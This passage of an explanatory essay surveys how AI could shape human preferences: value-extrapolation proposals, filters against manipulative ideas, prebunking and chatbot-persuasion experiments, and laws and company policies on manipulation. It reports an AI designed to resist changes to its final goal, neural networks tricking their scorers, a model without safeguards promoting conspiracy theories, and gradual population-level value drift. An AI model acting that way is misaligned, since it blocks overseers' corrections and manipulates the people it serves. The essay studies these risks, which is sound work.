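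3. Simulating the group would take far too much computing power at first, so the designers add a hint: the AI can serve its final goal for now by learning from real people.
4. If somebody later corrupts the real people, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out the group's conclusions directly.

In the riverside town, the AI would begin with the residents' own opinions. If a campaign turned them against the houses, the AI would ask whether the idealised group would have turned against the houses too. Dai thinks it should ask this as early as it can, rather than wait for residents to start contradicting each other, because a campaign might corrupt them all in the same direction. He also wants the AI to resist if real people try to change its final goal. That would stop the faction, but also any designers who realised they had described the idealised group badly.

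One reader suggested using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to a computation's results before it finishes. The AI would start the slow simulation and predict its result from what real people said.

Another reader doubted that people in a comfortable simulation could judge hardships they had never faced. The journalist Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it himself. Dai replied that idealised people could choose such experiences once they were ready. But they might reasonably refuse to be waterboarded, even if they needed the experience to decide well for everyone else. They might also guess that they were in a simulation and start looking after themselves instead of the people they represented.

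A third reader thought that reflection was itself the danger. Someone may conclude from a grand theory of society that she should kill a whole class of people, even though her gut feeling is that this is wrong. Dai didn't trust gut feelings in unfamiliar situations, but he came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other.

Isolation also harms moral development, as Dai saw it would for anyone who refuses outside contact. The idealised people at least have one another, but if they all share a prejudice against foreigners, they may reflect for a century without meeting anyone who could talk them out of it. They also bring their pasts with them, so a copy of a teenager who has already been to the summer camp will begin her reflection with the camp's loyalties.

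### Leaving the competition to AIs

In *decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way for real people to reflect without losing out to less thoughtful rivals. Suppose Alice and Bob both want influence over the future. If they compete in person, each will be tempted to adopt whatever beliefs help them win. Instead, each could have an AI earn money, protect them and fight if necessary, while they take their time deciding what they want. Once they know, they tell their AIs how to use the resources.

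This works only if the AIs reliably serve their owners and can shield them from the competition. Alice and Bob could also agree to stop competing, but they would have to stop any fighting and halt any economic growth that might give one of them an advantage.

Christiano sees persuasion as a weak point. Alice and Bob need to talk, because other people's knowledge and arguments help them think, but each conversation is also a chance to mislead. They could reflect separately for a long time, but when they met again, neither would know whether the other had decided to be deceptive. They might show each other detailed records of what they had done while apart, and they could agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, but Christiano expects all of this to be messy.

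Dai imagined a filter that would learn what an honest friend might naturally say and flag any message that didn't fit. But honest friends change their minds, so the filter would have to predict how they might do so without manipulation, which again requires telling genuine change from manipulated change. Without a good filter, small groups whose members trusted each other could still reflect well, but outsiders would not dare listen to their conclusions.

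Competition also corrects some errors, because a community that reasons badly normally loses influence to others with more accurate views. If AIs protected everyone's resources, that community could devote its whole share to a project based on a mistake. Christiano finds this a little frightening, though he still favours the separation on balance. A reader noted that people often argue and think partly to impress others and advance their careers, so it isn't clear how well they would argue or think if AIs took over the struggle for status and money.

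Limits on persuasion would also hurt people who can afford a lot of advertising or who do well in shouting matches, so they would have a reason to use these advantages before the limits took effect. The town's faction would hurry to finish its campaign too.

### Meeting new ideas without catching them

The memo *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, which describes value systems as possible traps, also argues for a "duty to listen" to anyone who finds a value system that might be much better than yours. A society can safely accept that duty only if it can sort the ideas before people consider them.

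The memo's most developed suggestion borrows from work at the Alignment Research Center, where researchers look for ways to tell from a neural network's inner workings whether it earned a high score by doing its job or by tricking the system that scores it. A powerful AI might similarly simulate a person meeting a new argument and check whether she changed her mind because the argument seemed sound to her or because it exploited something like a security flaw in her brain. Real people would see only the arguments that passed this check.

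Such a screen needs a criterion for which causes of a change are good. A strict screen might flag Daniel's love of jazz as an exploit, because no argument led him to it.

Another suggestion uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person prove a statement to another without revealing anything else. Alice and Bob agree on a property that any good value system should have. Alice proves that hers has it, and Bob can believe her without risking exposure to her value system. The difficulty is finding a property that matters morally and is precise enough to prove.

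Society could also try many ways of reflecting at once, each in a different part of the universe. In the memo's example, 10% of these attempts end with good values and 90% fall into traps, but the successful societies gain so much by trading with the others that their values end up 90% satisfied everywhere. This depends on the trapped societies wanting something they can trade for. A society whose new values required converting everyone else might not accept any deal.

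Whoever ran the screening would have great power over what people come to value, but the memo doesn't specify who that would be. Suppose a board examines 1,000 new value systems, of which 10 are traps and 50 are much better than anything people now believe. If it catches 90% of the traps and wrongly blocks 10% of everything else, one trap gets through and people never hear about five of the best systems. Letting people choose their own filters would avoid a central censor, but many would block anything that might change their minds.

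A milder measure would slow the spread of all ideas, without anyone having to judge them. In the contagion model, halving the rate at which people convert each other cuts a value's *R* from 3 to 1.5 and its final share of the town from two thirds to one third. But it would also cut the *R* of a good value from 1.8 to 0.9, and that value would die out.

Anyone who checks the results of extrapolation faces a similar danger. Suppose the ancient Greeks of Arbital's thought experiment built an AI to carry out CEV. If they looked at the future it had worked out, they might be so horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle that they cancelled it, or something in that future might hack their minds. But if they didn't look, they might miss a programming error that turned their world into paperclips.

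Arbital's single inspector couldn't spread a harmful idea to the rest of the team because she may answer only yes or no. But she could still do harm if the idea influenced her to say yes.

### Warning people beforehand

Most of these protections need technology that nobody has. Psychologists have tested simpler ones, including prebunking, which warns people about a manipulative technique before they encounter it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who in 1961 compared weakened arguments to vaccines because they prepare people to resist stronger ones.

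In the largest trial, researchers showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques such as scapegoating to roughly 5.4 million YouTube users. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported in 2022 that viewers who answered a question within a day were about 5% better at recognising the techniques. In five longer experiments with 11,759 participants, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the benefits of texts and videos could last a month, those of games faded sooner, and reminders helped.

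People who learn to recognise manipulation don't always get better at judging what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 participants, in which prebunking helped people tell truth from falsehood without making them distrust everything. But it also cites five studies, with 7,286 participants, in which people who learned to spot emotional manipulation got better at judging what was true only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

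In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a lesson from 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They identified 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to authority or fear, and taught them to some of the 749 American adults in their experiment. The full lesson also included a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7.

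The full lesson widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. It helped more with claims on unfamiliar topics, where the gap grew by 0.42 points, and it didn't reduce belief in true claims. The same lesson widened a language model's gap far more, from 0.77 to 2.06 points. This suggests that AI could help people spot manipulation, although the model had to judge facts rather than values. Without the reminder, a second model became worse at telling true claims from false ones because it began to doubt the true ones. Guo and colleagues point out that the same knowledge could help someone write more convincing falsehoods.

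A short warning may work better when people know they are talking to an AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with chatbots that were trying to change their minds. Some first read that chatbots can follow instructions to persuade people and may present information selectively. In the control groups, opinions moved about 8 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side. The warning cut this movement by 48%, without significantly reducing people's trust in AI in general.

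Warnings had no effect in the experiments on biased writing assistants. Perhaps people can argue back against a chatbot that is plainly making a case, but they don't treat a suggested sentence as an argument. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows how long their warning's protection lasts. They also haven't tested whether the warning makes people resist accurate information that would benefit them.

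### Correcting false beliefs

AI can also help people after they have come to believe something false. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study of 2,190 Americans who believed conspiracy theories. Each described a theory and the evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. This effect was much more durable than most of the political persuasion in the British experiments, possibly because people had learned specific facts that answered their own reasons for believing.

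The same method can spread false beliefs. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards was as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and people rated it more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. The standard version had similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories. A later conversation could also undo the increase in belief.

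For a value learner, such conversations are a real-world counterpart to CEV's clause about knowing more, and they have the same limit. They might undo the effect of the false rumour but probably not that of the summer camp. The outcome also depends on whose AI a resident talks to. If the faction's chatbot promises to correct her mistakes, she may trust it more than she would trust an ordinary campaigner.

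### What laws and companies forbid

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must materially distort their behaviour, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the system wasn't meant to distort behaviour. A separate clause forbids exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances.

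National authorities enforce the ban, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that tricked a pensioner into selling her home for almost nothing would clearly break the ban. A recommender that made a whole town slightly fonder of houses each year probably would not, because nobody could point to a particular decision and a significant harm. The Act's introductory text does mention harms that build up over time when it discusses vulnerable people, so slow influence isn't wholly outside the law.

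Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company tests its own models against the threshold, but it can measure how a few conversations affect volunteers much more easily than how years of use affect a population. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its own framework and left it to other policies.

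One of those policies is the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. It forbids them to steer users toward an agenda of their own, including by leaving out relevant facts. It also rules out content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, though it allows general persuasive writing. So the faction could request a forceful essay for everyone, but not messages aimed at the town's pensioners. In the large British study, factual claims helped chatbots persuade people far more than personal details did, so the rule seems to leave the more effective method available.

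Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should suspect that it is manipulating them. The constitution also says Claude should help people reason for themselves, because it talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

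OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to follow these documents and do most of the checking themselves. A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, and gradual changes are especially hard to check for. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, could examine Claude's conversations only one at a time. A model could obey its instructions in every conversation and still shift a population's values over ten years.

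### Governing how preferences form

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran treat this slow influence as the main thing to govern. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of the person's identity, and abstract values. A resident might want a quiet evening, hope to sell her house for a good price, think of herself as someone who protects nature, and value fairness. A system that learns from her clicks mostly learns about her momentary wants, and satisfying those may gradually weaken the other layers.

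In their model, the AI and the way people use it jointly determine what happens next:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here *x* is the state of the world, θ is the person's layered preferences and *b* is her beliefs. The AI chooses the action *a*, and training shapes that choice. Designers and institutions choose *m*, the "interaction structure", which includes how the system presents options and asks questions. A regulator could therefore ban a feature such as endless scrolling without having to show that the AI was trying to manipulate anyone.

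The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, but may use only policies that respect the limits on regret, factual error and influence described earlier. Kanwal and Tran want stricter requirements for systems that remember people, adapt to them and interact with them for years. They also call for tests that follow users over long periods, since testing single answers can't detect gradual change.

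Some evidence suggests that such influence already works on large groups. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which changing what 689,003 Facebook users saw had a tiny effect on the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, but followed the news less.

The proposal doesn't yet settle how to measure preferences, where to set the limits, or who should set them. Its limits also apply to one person at a time, and Kanwal and Tran leave the case of many people influencing one another to future work. This gap matters a great deal when a town makes a decision together. Suppose an AI may shift each resident's opinion of the houses by at most 2 points out of 100. If it moves half the residents up by 2 and half down by 2, the average stays at 51 and the town builds the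 houses. If it moves everyone down by 2, the average falls to 49 and the town keeps the common, even though the AI stayed within every resident's limit. A limit on the average shift would prevent this, but it could also stop the AI from telling everyone that the riverside floods.
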